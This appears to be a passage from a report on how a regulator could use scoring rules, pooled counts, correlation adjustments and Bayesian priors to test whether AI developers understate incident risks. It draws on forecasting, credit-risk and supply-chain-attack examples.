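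Suppose a developer forecasts a 10% chance of a common type of event whose true probability is 20%, and a 0.1% chance of a rare type whose true probability is 1%. The expected penalty in the table is how much worse this developer's score will be, on average, than an honest developer's. The weight of an event is how much its occurrence, compared with its absence, adds to the case against the developer.

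| | 20% stated as 10% | 1% stated as 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected Brier penalty | 0.0100 | 0.00008 |
| Expected logarithmic penalty | 0.044 | 0.014 |
| Weight of one event under Brier | 0.20 | 0.018 |
| Weight of one event under the logarithmic score | 0.81 | 2.31 |

The developer understates the rare risk tenfold and the common one only twofold. Yet if it makes equal numbers of each forecast, the rare type contributes less than 1% of the total expected penalty under the Brier score, compared with 24% under the logarithmic score. A single rare event counts about an eleventh as much as a common one under the Brier score, and almost three times as much under the logarithmic score.

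Suppose the developer makes 10 forecasts of the common type and 200 of the rare type, so that on average two events of each type happen. With a false alarm rate of at most 5%, a test based on the logarithmic score detects understatement 69% of the time, a test that counts all the events detects it 58% of the time, and a test based on the Brier score detects it 30% of the time. The Brier score does worse than plain counting because it gives almost no weight to the rare events, which are the strongest evidence of understatement.

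The logarithmic score has this advantage only if the regulator has a reasonable idea of the true probabilities. Lerch and colleagues note that small errors in either hypothesis reduce power only slightly. A regulator that expected a twofold understatement everywhere would give the rare events too little weight, though still far more than the Brier score does.

The same problem affects any average over a mixed set of questions. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with a base rate of 50% and 50 with a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the other questions has an average Brier score of 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but is moderately good at the other questions gets a better score, about 0.10. If Abaluck's validation events included many release dates and a few security incidents, an average Brier score would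 mostly measure how well someone predicts release dates.

Differences in Brier scores on rare events are also harder to test with standard methods. Serafini and colleagues simulated a realistic five-year forecast for Italy, with different probabilities in 8,993 areas. The usual confidence intervals, which assume a normal distribution, were unreliable for the Brier score because the score differences clustered around two values. For the logarithmic score, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 88% to 96% of the time, which the researchers considered acceptable.

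A regulator that cares mostly about serious incidents would reward alarmism if it scored only the forecasts that preceded one. In one of Lerch and colleagues' simulations, a forecaster who always predicted values far too high had ten times the mean squared error of the ideal forecaster, but did better on the most extreme 5% of outcomes. The regulator also has to score the forecasts that no incident followed, even though each carries little information.

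### The price of the logarithmic score

The logarithmic score's sensitivity to rare events also makes it easier for one event to dominate a developer's record. If the true probability is 10%, the expected penalties for understating it are:

| Stated probability | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.021 |
| 3.3% | 0.0044 | 0.046 |
| 1% | 0.0081 | 0.14 |
| 0.1% | 0.0098 | 0.37 |
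| 0% | 0.0100 | infinite |

If the true probability is 10%, stating 0.1% worsens the expected Brier score by little more than twice as much as stating 3.3%. Stephen Jewson, in *The problem with the Brier score*, considers this leniency towards very low forecasts a reason to abandon the score. At the same true probability, a forecast of zero has a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 25%. Jewson finds this absurd, because the zero forecast rules out something that happens one time in ten. A regulator comparing evaluators by Brier score could therefore rank one that denies a risk altogether above one that overstates it. *Decoding the Atmosphere*, a study of weather forecasts, finds that Brier and logarithmic scores mostly agree but differ substantially at extreme probabilities.

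But with an infinite penalty, a developer that once gives an event zero probability and is wrong can never recover, however good its other forecasts are. Even a finite penalty can outweigh all the other forecasts. If an event happens after a developer put it at 0.1%, it adds 6.9 to the developer's logarithmic score, about as much as 66 forecasts of 10% for events that don't happen. This is reasonable if the event clearly happened, because a one-in-a-thousand event is strong evidence against the forecast. It is much less reasonable if people dispute whether the event met the definition.

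Mistakes in recording outcomes are especially damaging for low forecasts. Paleka and colleagues show that when some outcomes are recorded wrongly, a forecaster can get a better logarithmic score by keeping its probabilities away from zero than by stating the true ones. Suppose a developer honestly states a risk of 0.1%, but the regulator wrongly records an event in 1% of quiet cases. The recorded rate would be about 1.1%, and the developer would seem to have understated its risk elevenfold. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1–5% in an earlier project that used AI search to settle forecasting questions.

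A floor can cap the penalty for an event at, say, the penalty for a forecast of 0.1%, but *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training a language model to forecast events, notes that a logarithmic score with a floor is no longer proper. With a floor of 0.1%, a developer that states zero receives the same penalty after an event as one that states 0.1%, and a slightly smaller penalty when nothing happens. A developer that wants the best expected score should state zero whenever the true risk is below about 0.27%.

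A regulator can remove any advantage in stating zero by raising every forecast below 0.1% to 0.1% before scoring it, whatever the outcome. Stated risks of 0.1% and 0.001% then receive the same score, but the regulator would need an enormous record to test that difference anyway.

The regulator can also limit how much one event counts as evidence. In the betting test described earlier, an event multiplies the regulator's money by the suspected k. If the regulator never bets on a k above 10, a single disputed event multiplies the money by at most 10, which isn't enough on its own to reach the threshold of 20. The test's guarantee against false alarms still holds with this limit.

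### Can anyone measure skill at forecasting rare events?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that track records can't show who is good at forecasting very rare events. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they imagine two forecasters who answer different sets of questions, each with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always states the true probability. The other does the same, except that it says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or about a trillion under the Brier score, for a 95% chance that the first scores better.

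The cautious forecaster never states a probability below ε, here 0.01. The two forecasters differ only on questions with a true probability below ε, which make up a share ε of all questions. On those questions, the expected score difference is proportional to ε under the logarithmic score and ε² under the Brier score. Averaged over all questions, it is proportional to ε² and ε³ respectively. The number of forecasts needed to tell the two apart grows with the inverse square of this difference, so it scales as 1/ε⁴, or 10⁸, under the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶, or 10¹², under the Brier score.

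Much of this comes from having the forecasters answer different questions, so luck on the other 99% of questions doesn't cancel out. If they answered the same questions, their scores would be identical on that 99%, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under either score. Only about 1,000 of these would be about events with a true probability below 1%, so a regulator that asked only about such rare events would need about 1,000 forecasts rather than a trillion. Making that many forecasts would still take the five developers in the reference case 50 years.

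The example also concerns a forecaster who *overstates* small risks, whereas the regulator worries about developers that understate them. Narayanan and Kapoor say that skill evaluation is "extremely sensitive to underestimation of tail risks", because a forecaster who gives an event zero probability gets an infinite penalty if it happens. In their example, a forecaster who rounded every probability below 1% down to zero would get that penalty after 20,000 questions on average, compared with the hundred million needed to expose the one who rounded up.

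This applies only to extreme understatement under the logarithmic score. If a forecaster instead stated a tenth of every risk below 1%, the regulator would need around 100,000 shared questions, roughly as many as for the cautious forecaster. Understatement is easy to catch when a developer calls something practically impossible and it happens. In the reference case, a threefold understatement of a 10% risk takes 23 years to catch, or about 90 forecasts, so Narayanan and Kapoor's figures do not show that scoring such forecasts is hopeless.

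Their argument is stronger against using those results to judge forecasts of catastrophe. A forecaster can do very well on ordinary questions and still be wrong by orders of magnitude about rare events, because the rare events hardly affect the average score. They also doubt that skill carries over between very different subjects. A good record on elections, for example, wouldn't make someone's forecast of an alien landing credible. They still see a use for forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark results and economic effects, where a track record can accumulate.

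### Scores as payments

A regulator could also charge developers according to their scores. It then wouldn't have to wait for a statistically significant result, because under a proper score, understating a risk raises the developer's expected charge from the first forecast.

Understating a risk raises the expected score only slightly. Under the Brier score, the expected increase is the square of the misstatement, as Hoessly (2025) notes in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*. Stating 5% instead of an honest 10% therefore adds an expected 0.0025 per forecast, while an event raises an honest developer's score by 0.80, or 320 times as much. Under the logarithmic score, the understatement adds an expected 0.021 and an event adds 2.2, about 106 times as much.

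*Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay 2025) finds the same imbalance between skill and luck in football prediction contests. By MacKay's method, honest reporting would need 144 forecasts, or 36 years for one reference-case developer, to have about an 84% chance of a better Brier score than reporting half the risk. A payment scheme can work even when the honest report scores worse in a particular period, but the expected penalty must exceed what the developer gains by understating the risk.

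Suppose a developer gains $1 million from each forecast in which it halves the risk. The regulator could make the payments large enough to cancel this gain. An honest developer would then face the following extra bill whenever an event happened, compared with what it would pay if nothing happened:

| True risk and understatement to deter | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 10% stated as 5% | $320 million | $106 million |
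| 1% stated as 0.5% | $39 billion | $2.4 billion |

The logarithmic score is clearly better for payments, especially when events are rare. Even then, the regulator would have to charge an honest developer $2.4 billion for one unlucky event to remove a gain of $1 million. The regulator could return the average bill as a fixed subsidy, but the developer would still bear the risk of the $2.4 billion charge.

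MacKay describes a proper score designed for paying someone to forecast earthquakes. A forecaster who states probability p receives 1 − p units of pay, minus −ln p units if an earthquake happens. One who states one in a million gets almost full pay in quiet periods but loses nearly 14 units in an earthquake. One who states 10% gives up a tenth of a unit every time and loses only another 2.3 units in an earthquake. An AI developer who believes the risk is 10% but states 5% would lose 0.019 units on average, so the stakes would have to be about as high as with the logarithmic score.

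Whichever score the regulator chooses, the payment has to change in proportion to it. MacKay warns that a bonus for passing a threshold makes a proper score improper. For example, a regulator might reward any developer whose Brier scores for the year add up to less than 0.03. In a year without events, four honest forecasts of 10% add up to 0.04, so the honest developer gets no bonus. Four forecasts of 5% add up to only 0.01, so halving the stated risk would earn the bonus in the 66% of years that have no events.

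Payments can also deter only those developers that know they are understating the risk. A developer that sincerely believes its risk is 5% expects to pay the least by reporting 5%, even if the true risk is 10%.

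## Pooling across event types and developers

A regulator that adds up all 20 of the yearly forecasts in the reference case will see two events a year on average, instead of 0.4 at a single developer. If all five developers have the same optimism factor, detecting it takes a fifth as long. A threefold understatement would take about four and a half years to catch instead of 23, and a twofold one nine years instead of 45.

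This calculation assumes that the events are independent, so that an incident at one developer does not change the chance of an incident at another, and that the same bias affects every forecast in the total. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI developers.

### One attack, several victims

On May 11, 2026, a hacking group called TeamPCP slipped malicious code into TanStack, a collection of free software packages for building websites. The wider campaign compromised more than 170 packages that day, including TanStack's, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack*. The malware infected two employee devices at OpenAI and stole what OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) describes as limited credential material from its code repositories. The French AI company Mistral, also a victim, traced its part of the incident to a developer's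 device (Mistral, 2026). Compromised versions of Mistral's packages were online for a few hours.

Suppose both companies had forecast the chance that a compromised package would infect an employee's device within the year. The regulator would have recorded two events, both from the same attack.

Other shared tools create the same problem. Attackers compromised LiteLLM, a free library that programmers use with AI models, at least twice in 2026. In the earlier attack, the malicious versions were online for only 40 minutes, yet SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports an estimate of 2,500 affected organizations. That estimate is a reconstruction of who was exposed and still needs independent checking. TeamPCP was behind this attack too. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that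 in October users downloaded another malicious version about 49,000 times in roughly two hours.

Events can also cluster at a single developer. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack* describes a similar attack in late March, less than two months before TanStack. OpenAI responded by speeding up new protections, but the two devices infected in May didn't have them yet. Once such protections are in place everywhere, one incident might make the next *less* likely.

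Similarity between models could be another common cause, since a trick that defeats one model's safeguards may work on others. The evidence for this is indirect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, but the questions were about world events rather than safety failures, and some of the answers may have leaked into the training data. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on the baseline, because some questions are hard for all models.

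A regulator faces a similar choice of baseline. If every developer raises its forecasts when a new type of attack appears, the stated probabilities already include the shared danger. Only the remaining correlation affects the test.

### How much 20 correlated forecasts are worth

Suppose that N forecasts have the same probability and that every pair of outcomes has a correlation of r. Let v be the variance of a single outcome. The variance of the total number of events is Nv, plus rv for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the observed frequency:

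v(1 + (N − 1)r) / N

With n independent forecasts, the variance would be v/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent forecasts that would carry as much information:

n = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

With 20 forecasts a year and r = 0.1, the effective number of forecasts is 20/2.9, or about 7 a year. Even if the regulator adds more forecasts, the effective number can't rise above 1/r, or 10 a year.

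If each event has a 10% chance in a given year, a correlation of 0.1 means that once one has happened, the chance of any particular other event that year is 19%. No one has measured this correlation for AI incidents. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that in trials that assign whole classes or clinics to a treatment, most such correlations lie between 0 and 0.20, though the range is very wide. These trials are a weak guide to cyberattacks, but they suggest that 0.1 isn't an extreme assumption.

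The next table shows the waits for 80% power against k = 3, multiplied by N/n. This scaling assumes that all pairs of events in the same year have the same correlation and that different years are independent.

| Correlation (r) | Effective forecasts per year, out of 20 | Years, all five developers pooled | Years, one developer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 4.5 | 23 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 9 | 26 |
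| 0.1 | 7 | 13 | 30 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 22 | 36 |

At r = 0.1, pooling cuts the wait to a bit less than half. At r = 0.2, the pooled test takes about as long as a test of one developer whose events are independent.

A regulator that ignores the correlation will also accuse honest developers too often. In a pooled test after four years, forecasts of 3.3% add up to 2.7 expected events. If the events are independent, a cut-off of seven gives a false alarm rate of about 2% and 70% power against k = 3. If the risk instead rises and falls from year to year for all developers together, enough to produce a correlation of 0.1 (a beta-binomial model), the same cut-off gives a false alarm rate of about 10%. The cut-off must rise to nine to bring that rate back below 5%, which reduces power to about 40%.

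Treating related questions as independent can cause much larger errors. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) studied a method that checks experts against questions with known answers before relying on their other judgments. The standard check assumes the questions are independent, but they often concern the same quantity in several regions or years, so one surprise can make every expert look wrong. In Calleo's simulations, a check meant to reject 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. For three real studies, he estimated that 18 to 21 questions provided only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, though conclusions about individual experts depended on how he modeled the dependence.

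The regulator can avoid having to estimate r by changing how it bets. In the betting test described earlier, it multiplied its money after every forecast, which is only safe if each stated probability is still right once the earlier outcomes are known. Events in the same year may fail this condition. Instead, it could stake half of its money once a year and spread the stake equally over all 20 forecasts. At a stated probability of 3.3%, a winning bet returns 30 times its stake, so:

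- a year without events halves the money
- one event increases it by a quarter
- two events double it, and each further event adds another 0.75 of the starting amount

If the stated probabilities are right, the money stays the same on average, however strongly the events within a year are correlated. The chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting amount is therefore still at most 5%. If all five developers have k = 3 and r is 0.1, the money would take about nine or ten years on average to reach that amount.

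### 800 borrowers and no defaults

Banks have the same difficulty with borrowers who almost never default. Pluto and Tasche (2005), in *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, imagined a bank with 800 borrowers in three rating grades and no defaults in a year. To find an upper bound on the best grade's default probability, they assumed that all three grades were equally risky. This is the most cautious case, because the best grade can't be riskier than the others, and it let them use all 800 borrowers in the estimate.

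If defaults are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)⁸⁰⁰. This falls to 1% when p is 0.57%, so the bank can be 99% confident that the true probability is no higher than that.

They then let the economy affect everyone. In their model, the value of each borrower's assets depends partly on a factor that all borrowers share and partly on the borrower's own luck, and a borrower defaults when the value falls below a threshold. They set the correlation between asset values at 12%, the lowest figure in the international banking rules for corporate loans. The bounds became much higher:

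| Confidence level | Upper bound, independent defaults | Upper bound, 12% asset correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.09% | 0.15% |
| 95% | 0.37% | 1.31% |
| 99% | 0.57% | 2.65% |
| 99.9% | 0.86% | 5.29% |

The 99% bound is more than four times higher because a good year for the economy could have protected all 800 borrowers at once. The bank would need only about 170 independent borrowers to get the same bound of 2.65%.

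The correlation between the defaults themselves is much weaker than 12%, at only about 0.01 for borrowers with a 1% chance of default. But 800 borrowers form almost 320,000 pairs, so even this weak correlation matters. It matters more at high confidence levels, where the bank has to allow for an unusually lucky year. A single effective sample size can't reflect how the effect changes with the confidence level, so a regulator that wants to be very sure a developer is safe should expect correlation to increase the data it needs by more than the simple formula implies.

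After five years without a default among the same borrowers, the 99% bound was 0.30%, down from 2.65% after one year, almost a ninefold improvement from five times the data. The bound fell so far because a single lucky year can explain one year without defaults, while five such years would take several lucky years in a row. This result assumes that the effects of economic conditions fade quickly, with a correlation of 0.3 between one year and the next. Pluto and Tasche chose 0.3 because they felt that defaults five years apart should be nearly independent, and they call their parameters "purely exemplary".

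For AI developers, this suggests that five years of forecasts from one developer may be more informative than one year from five developers, even though both contain 20 forecasts. In *Probability of default validation*, Blümke proposes building the common factor into the test by calculating the likelihood ratio from a model like Pluto and Tasche's instead of from one with independent defaults.

### Overlapping forecast windows

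A regulator might try to get more data by asking for a new forecast every quarter, each covering the following 12 months. This gives four times as many forecasts as asking once a year, but a single incident in December would count as an event in four of them. If evaluators like Abaluck's issued new forecasts every month for the next one, three, six and twelve months, one incident could settle as many as 22 forecasts (1 + 3 + 6 + 12).

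For rare events, the correlation between two windows is roughly the share of time they have in common. One-year windows that start a quarter apart share nine months, so their correlation is 0.75. It is 0.5 for windows two quarters apart and 0.25 for three. Each window overlaps with earlier and later ones, so over a long record the variance of the average rises by a factor of

1 + 2(0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 4

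This cancels the whole gain from having four times as many forecasts.

European guidelines let banks use overlapping one-year windows when they compare predicted with actual default rates. Kurth, Nendel and Streicher (2023), in *A Hypothesis Test for the Long-Term Calibration in Rating Systems*, developed a test that accounts for the overlap. In an example with 60 quarterly starting dates and 50 customers at each, the range of default rates consistent with accurate predictions was almost twice as wide when the customers stayed the same as when they changed every quarter. By a normal approximation, if a regulator ignored a doubling of this range, a test meant to flag 5% of honest developers would flag about 20%.

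Quarterly forecasts are still useful because they show how quickly a developer changes its estimate after bad news, and they make the result depend less on when the year starts. But the regulator should count events over periods that don't overlap. Similarly, *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) analyzed 8,968 daily forecasts per team from a U.S. intelligence tournament, but these covered only 76 questions. The tournament averaged the daily scores within each question first, so that long-running questions didn't dominate.

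Forecast windows that are still open cause a different error. Suppose an honest industry has made 80 forecasts of 10% over four years, and eight events have happened. Halfway through the fifth year, another event happens. If the regulator counts it right away, the record has nine events in 81 settled forecasts, or 11%. The record leaves out the other 19 forecasts for that year because nothing has happened yet.

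Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, found this effect on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Of 2,018 settled questions, only 35 had a deadline after the data were collected, but including them raised the frequency of events, relative to the forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points. That would be a large error for events with a stated probability of 3.3%. Lehmann's remedy is to leave out every forecast whose deadline hasn't passed, even if the event has already happened. If the regulator can arrange it in advance, a better option is to have developers state a probability for each month or quarter, so that the regulator can compare forecasts with outcomes up to any date.

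### How accurate forecasts hide optimistic ones

Even when events are independent, pooling can hide a large bias. Suppose a developer forecasts ten types of minor incident a year and correctly gives each a 20% probability. It also forecasts four types of serious incident and gives each a 3.3% probability when the true figure is 10%.

| | Stated expected count per year | True expected count per year | Optimism factor (k) |
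|---|---|---|---|
| Minor incidents | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1 |
| Serious incidents | 0.13 | 0.40 | 3 |
| All incidents | 2.13 | 2.40 | 1.1 |

Over ten years, the developer forecasts 21.3 events and about 24 are expected to occur, a gap that could easily be chance. The cut-off for the pooled count is 29 events, which the developer would reach 15% of the time. Counting only serious incidents would give the regulator a 57% chance of catching the developer. Reaching 80% power takes about 160 years with the pooled count and 23 with serious incidents alone, so including the ten extra forecasts a year makes the test take about seven times as long.

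A developer could deliberately hide an understated risk by adding many forecasts that are easy to get right. Overstating the risk of minor incidents would work even better. If the developer stated 23% when the true risk was 20%, its total forecast would be slightly higher than the true total, and the understatement would never show up in the pooled count.

A likelihood ratio solves the problem if the regulator knows which forecasts to suspect. If it suspects that only the serious forecasts are too low, the minor incidents have the same probability under both hypotheses and drop out of the ratio. The test then takes 23 years, the same as scoring the serious forecasts alone. But a regulator that suspected a threefold understatement everywhere would give a minor incident about one and a half times as much weight as a serious one, which is worse than a plain count.

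Testing each category separately means the regulator doesn't have to guess in advance which one has the problem. With two categories, it can test each at the 2.5% level, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5% even when the categories are correlated. Catching the understatement of serious incidents then takes 26 years instead of 23, a delay small enough to be worth accepting.

The number of years needed rises quickly as the categories get narrower. With only one true event of each type every ten years, the regulator would need 125 years to test each of the four serious types separately at the 1.25% level. It seems best to use two or three broad categories, grouped by severity, and to fix them before any outcomes are known. A less rigid alternative is a hierarchical model, which estimates a separate bias for each category but also uses data from the other categories.

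Merkle and Hartman's decompositions are better for diagnosis than for testing. A standard decomposition splits the average Brier score into three parts: how uncertain the events were, how far the stated probabilities were from the observed frequencies (miscalibration), and how well the forecaster separated events that happened from ones that didn't (discrimination). Merkle and Hartman extended this to questions with unequal weights and different kinds of answers. In the intelligence tournament, one of the four teams had the best discrimination but the worst miscalibration and the worst overall score. A regulator could give minor incidents less weight so that they don't dominate the average.

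Two details of the paper's method would cause problems with rare harmful events. To combine questions whose answers have nothing in common, the method shuffles the answers at random and averages over many shuffles. For a yes-or-no question, half of the shuffles turn a 3.3% forecast of an incident into a 96.7% forecast of no incident. This moves both the average forecast and the average frequency toward 50%, which hides a general tendency to understate risk. The regulator can prevent this by always scoring the probability that the incident happens, an option the paper also discusses. The second problem is that the main analysis rounds forecasts to the nearest 10%, which would turn both 3.3% and 0.1% into zero.

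Their method also requires all forecasters to answer the same questions. It would suit outside evaluators better than developers reporting on themselves.

### Testing the industry and testing one developer

The pooled wait of four and a half years is for testing whether the industry as a whole understates its risk. Finding out which developer does so takes much longer. After four and a half years, a separate 5% test of one developer with k = 3 would have only 27% power.

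The industry test also depends on how many developers are optimistic. The next table uses the short formula from the single-developer case and assumes that every optimistic developer has k = 3, the rest are honest, and events are independent.

| Optimistic developers, out of five | Optimism factor of the total | Years to 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 8 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 15 |
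| 2 | 1.4 | 37 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 160 |

If only one developer is optimistic, the regulator would do far better to test the five separately at the 1% level, which takes 34 years. The industry test is useful when most developers err in the same direction, which is quite plausible if they face similar commercial pressure or estimate risk in similar ways.

A failed industry test wouldn't justify penalizing any particular company, but the regulator could still act on it. If the industry had seven events when its forecasts implied three, the regulator could double every developer's stated risk until the record improved, or intervene at a lower stated risk. An honest developer would lose something under either policy, so it would have a reason to supply evidence that its forecasts were better than its competitors'.

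An outside evaluator of the kind Abaluck proposes, by contrast, would forecast events at all five labs, so all 20 forecasts would come from the same forecaster. The pooled test would then identify who was wrong, and it would be more reasonable to assume that the forecasts share a bias. If the events were independent, it would take four and a half years to catch an evaluator that understated every risk threefold.

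### Several forecasts of the same event

When two forecasters predict the same events, luck cancels out wherever their forecasts agree. If they agree on 16 of 20 events, the comparison depends only on the other four.

In an example from Merkle and Hartman, this sharpens the comparison between the two best teams. The teams' discrimination scores had overlapping 90% intervals, 0.56 to 0.63 and 0.55 to 0.61, but the interval for the difference between them was 0.003 to 0.050, which excludes zero. These intervals reflect only the random shuffling of answers, not how much the result would change with a different set of 76 questions.

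Pairing doesn't cancel luck if one forecaster gives a lower probability for every event. If one states 10% for all 20 events and the other states 3.3%, the comparison depends only on how many of them happen. The regulator still has to allow for correlation, because a single large attack that hits several developers would favor the higher forecast even if the lower one were right.

An outside panel that forecasts events at every developer seems more practical than having developers forecast one another's incidents. Developers would have little inside information about their competitors and an interest in making them look dangerous. The regulator could use the panel's probabilities as the alternative in its test instead of guessing k. If the developer states 3.3% and the panel states 10%, the regulator can bet at the developer's odds using the panel's probability.

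This doesn't make the developer's own events arrive any faster, so the regulator would still need about 17 years on average to multiply its money twentyfold from the four events a year at one developer with k = 3. But it can check the panel first. Clearing an honest developer of a threefold understatement takes seven to eight years, while clearing an honest panel that forecasts all 20 events takes about a year and a half if the events are independent, and more than four years if r is 0.1. Once the panel has a record, the regulator can compare its forecasts with a developer's on the day both are made.

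But the panel's record is also a pooled total, so the panel could be right on average and still be wrong about one developer, perhaps because that developer has a safeguard the panel doesn't know about. A threefold gap between the two forecasts is a good reason to ask the developer to explain its number, but it doesn't prove that the developer is wrong.

Adding members to the panel may not help much either, especially if they are AI systems. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports error correlations high enough that three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

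## Bayesian estimates of a developer's optimism

A regulator can use a significance test to decide whether to flag a developer. But when it receives a new forecast of 3.3%, it also has to decide what risk to plan for, which requires an estimate of the optimism factor k and a measure of that estimate's uncertainty. Bayesian methods give both after any number of years, provided the regulator states what it believed about the developer before seeing any outcomes.

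### Honest or three times too low

The simplest version has only two hypotheses: the developer is honest, or its true risk is k times the stated one. Let m be the expected count that the developer stated and n the number of events that happened. Under the Poisson distribution, the chance of n events is e^(−m) × mⁿ / n! if the developer is honest and e^(−km) × (km)ⁿ / n! if it is optimistic. Dividing the second by the first cancels mⁿ and n!, which leaves the Bayes factor:

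kⁿ × e^(−(k − 1)m)

This is the likelihood ratio from Wald's test, calculated for a whole record at once. The regulator multiplies it by the odds of optimism it would have given before seeing the record, then converts the resulting odds to a probability.

Take k = 3 and m = 1.2, which a developer that states 3.3% for each of four yearly events reaches after nine years. The exponential term is then e^(−2.4), or 0.091, and each event triples it. The last two columns start from prior probabilities of 50% and 10% that the developer is optimistic:

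| Events | Bayes factor | Probability of optimism, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.091 (11 to 1 for honesty) | 8% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.27 (3.7 to 1 for honesty) | 21% | 3% |
| 2 | 0.82 (1.2 to 1 for honesty) | 45% | 8% |
| 3 | 2.45 (about 2.5 to 1 for optimism) | 71% | 21% |
| 5 | 22 (22 to 1 for optimism) | 96% | 71% |

Three events where the developer forecast 1.2 are weak evidence of optimism, because an honest developer would have three or more 12% of the time. Starting with a 10% probability that the developer is optimistic, instead of 50%, divides the odds by nine, which has the same effect as removing two events. A trusting regulator who starts at 10% will therefore always need two more events than a suspicious one who starts at 50% to reach the same estimate. At one event every two and a half years, two events take about five years.

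The result also depends on which k the regulator chooses. For three events and m = 1.2, the Bayes factor is largest at k = 2.5, where it is only 2.6. For k = 10 it is 0.02, or 49 to 1 in favor of honesty. A developer could truthfully announce that its record was strong evidence against a tenfold understatement, even though the same record is weak evidence for a threefold one.

### Estimating k

Instead of picking one value, the regulator can spread its belief over every possible k. A gamma distribution makes the arithmetic easy. Its density is proportional to k^(a − 1) × e^(−bk), and its mean is a/b. As a function of k, the Poisson probability of the outcomes is proportional to kⁿ × e^(−km). Multiplying the two gives another gamma distribution, so the update rule is:

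- add the number of events to a
- add the stated expected count to b

The new estimate of k is (a + n)/(b + m). The prior acts like an imaginary earlier record in which the developer forecast b events and had a events.

Suppose a skeptical regulator chooses a = 2 and b = 1. Its first estimate of k is 2, and it gives a 90% probability to the range from 0.4 to 4.7. A trusting regulator chooses a = 4 and b = 4, for an estimate of 1 and a range from 0.3 to 1.9. Both then watch the reference-case developer with k = 3, which has about as many events as its true risk implies:

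| Years | Events | Stated expected count | Skeptical estimate of k (90% interval) | Trusting estimate of k (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.40 | 2.1 (0.6–4.5) | 1.1 (0.4–2.1) |
| 10 | 4 | 1.33 | 2.6 (1.1–4.5) | 1.5 (0.7–2.5) |
| 20 | 8 | 2.67 | 2.7 (1.5–4.3) | 1.8 (1.0–2.7) |

After 20 years the developer has had three times as many events as it forecast, and the trusting regulator's interval still excludes the true value. The skeptical regulator would assign an 80% probability to the real risk being more than twice the stated risk, and the trusting regulator would assign 32%.

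### How long the prior dominates

The estimate is a weighted average of the prior mean, a/b, and the developer's ratio of observed to forecast events, n/m. The prior has weight b/(b + m), so the developer's record has half the weight once m reaches b. For the developer with k = 3, which forecasts 0.13 events a year, that takes seven and a half years under the skeptical prior and 30 under the trusting one. If events occur at the true rate, the estimate under the trusting prior reaches 2 after 30 years and 2.5 after 90.

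An honest developer with the same true risk states 0.4 events a year, so its record gets half the weight in the skeptical regulator's estimate after two and a half years, and in the trusting regulator's after ten. After ten years and four events, the skeptical estimate has fallen to 1.2 and the trusting estimate is still 1.0, both close to the true value of 1. The skeptical estimate has a 90% interval of 0.5 to 2.1.

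The difference between the two developers creates a bad incentive. When a developer understates its risk threefold, the regulator's prior outweighs the record for three times as long, just as a significance test takes three times as long. The developer benefits from this delay if the regulator starts out trusting it. If the prior starts above 1, the developer gains by stating enough risk for its record to change the estimate sooner, though it also has to accept a few years of suspicion that it may not deserve.

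### Priors that flag a clean record

The Jeffreys test, a standard tool of bank supervisors, shows what can go wrong when a supervisor tries not to hold an opinion. It compares a bank's stated default probability with a Bayesian estimate from its loans. The prior is a beta distribution with both parameters set to 0.5, a common choice when the prior should contain as little information as possible. The test adds the number of defaults to one parameter and the number of loans that did not default to the other. The result is red if the chance that the true default rate lies *below* the stated one is 5% or less, orange if it is between 5% and 10%, and green above that.

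In *Model Validation for Credit Risk*, Folpmers (2022) describes a group of six loans for which the bank stated a default probability of 0.03%, the lowest that international rules allow. None defaulted, yet the test gives only a 4.89% probability that the true default rate is below 0.03%, which is a red result. The bank needs at least seven loans without a default to avoid a red result and at least 27 to get a green one. The prior puts only a 1.1% probability on default rates below 0.03%, so the test is red before the bank has made any loans.

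Supervisors are supposed to demand a remedy after a red result, but a bank that gets one with zero defaults cannot reduce its defaults any further. Folpmers suggests either overruling the result as "not available" or accepting it as healthy skepticism towards very low estimates. If the result is accepted, the bank could merge the group with the next one up, which might have a stated risk of 0.06%. He leaves the choice to professional judgment in each case.

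An AI developer that states a 3.3% risk for each of four events would easily pass the Jeffreys test after a quiet year, in which none of them happens, with a result of 41%. A developer that states 0.1% would get 7%, which is an orange flag, and would need a second quiet year to turn green. For very low forecasts, the more skeptical response seems right to me, because a developer that claims a risk of one in a thousand should have more evidence for it than one year without any of the four events.

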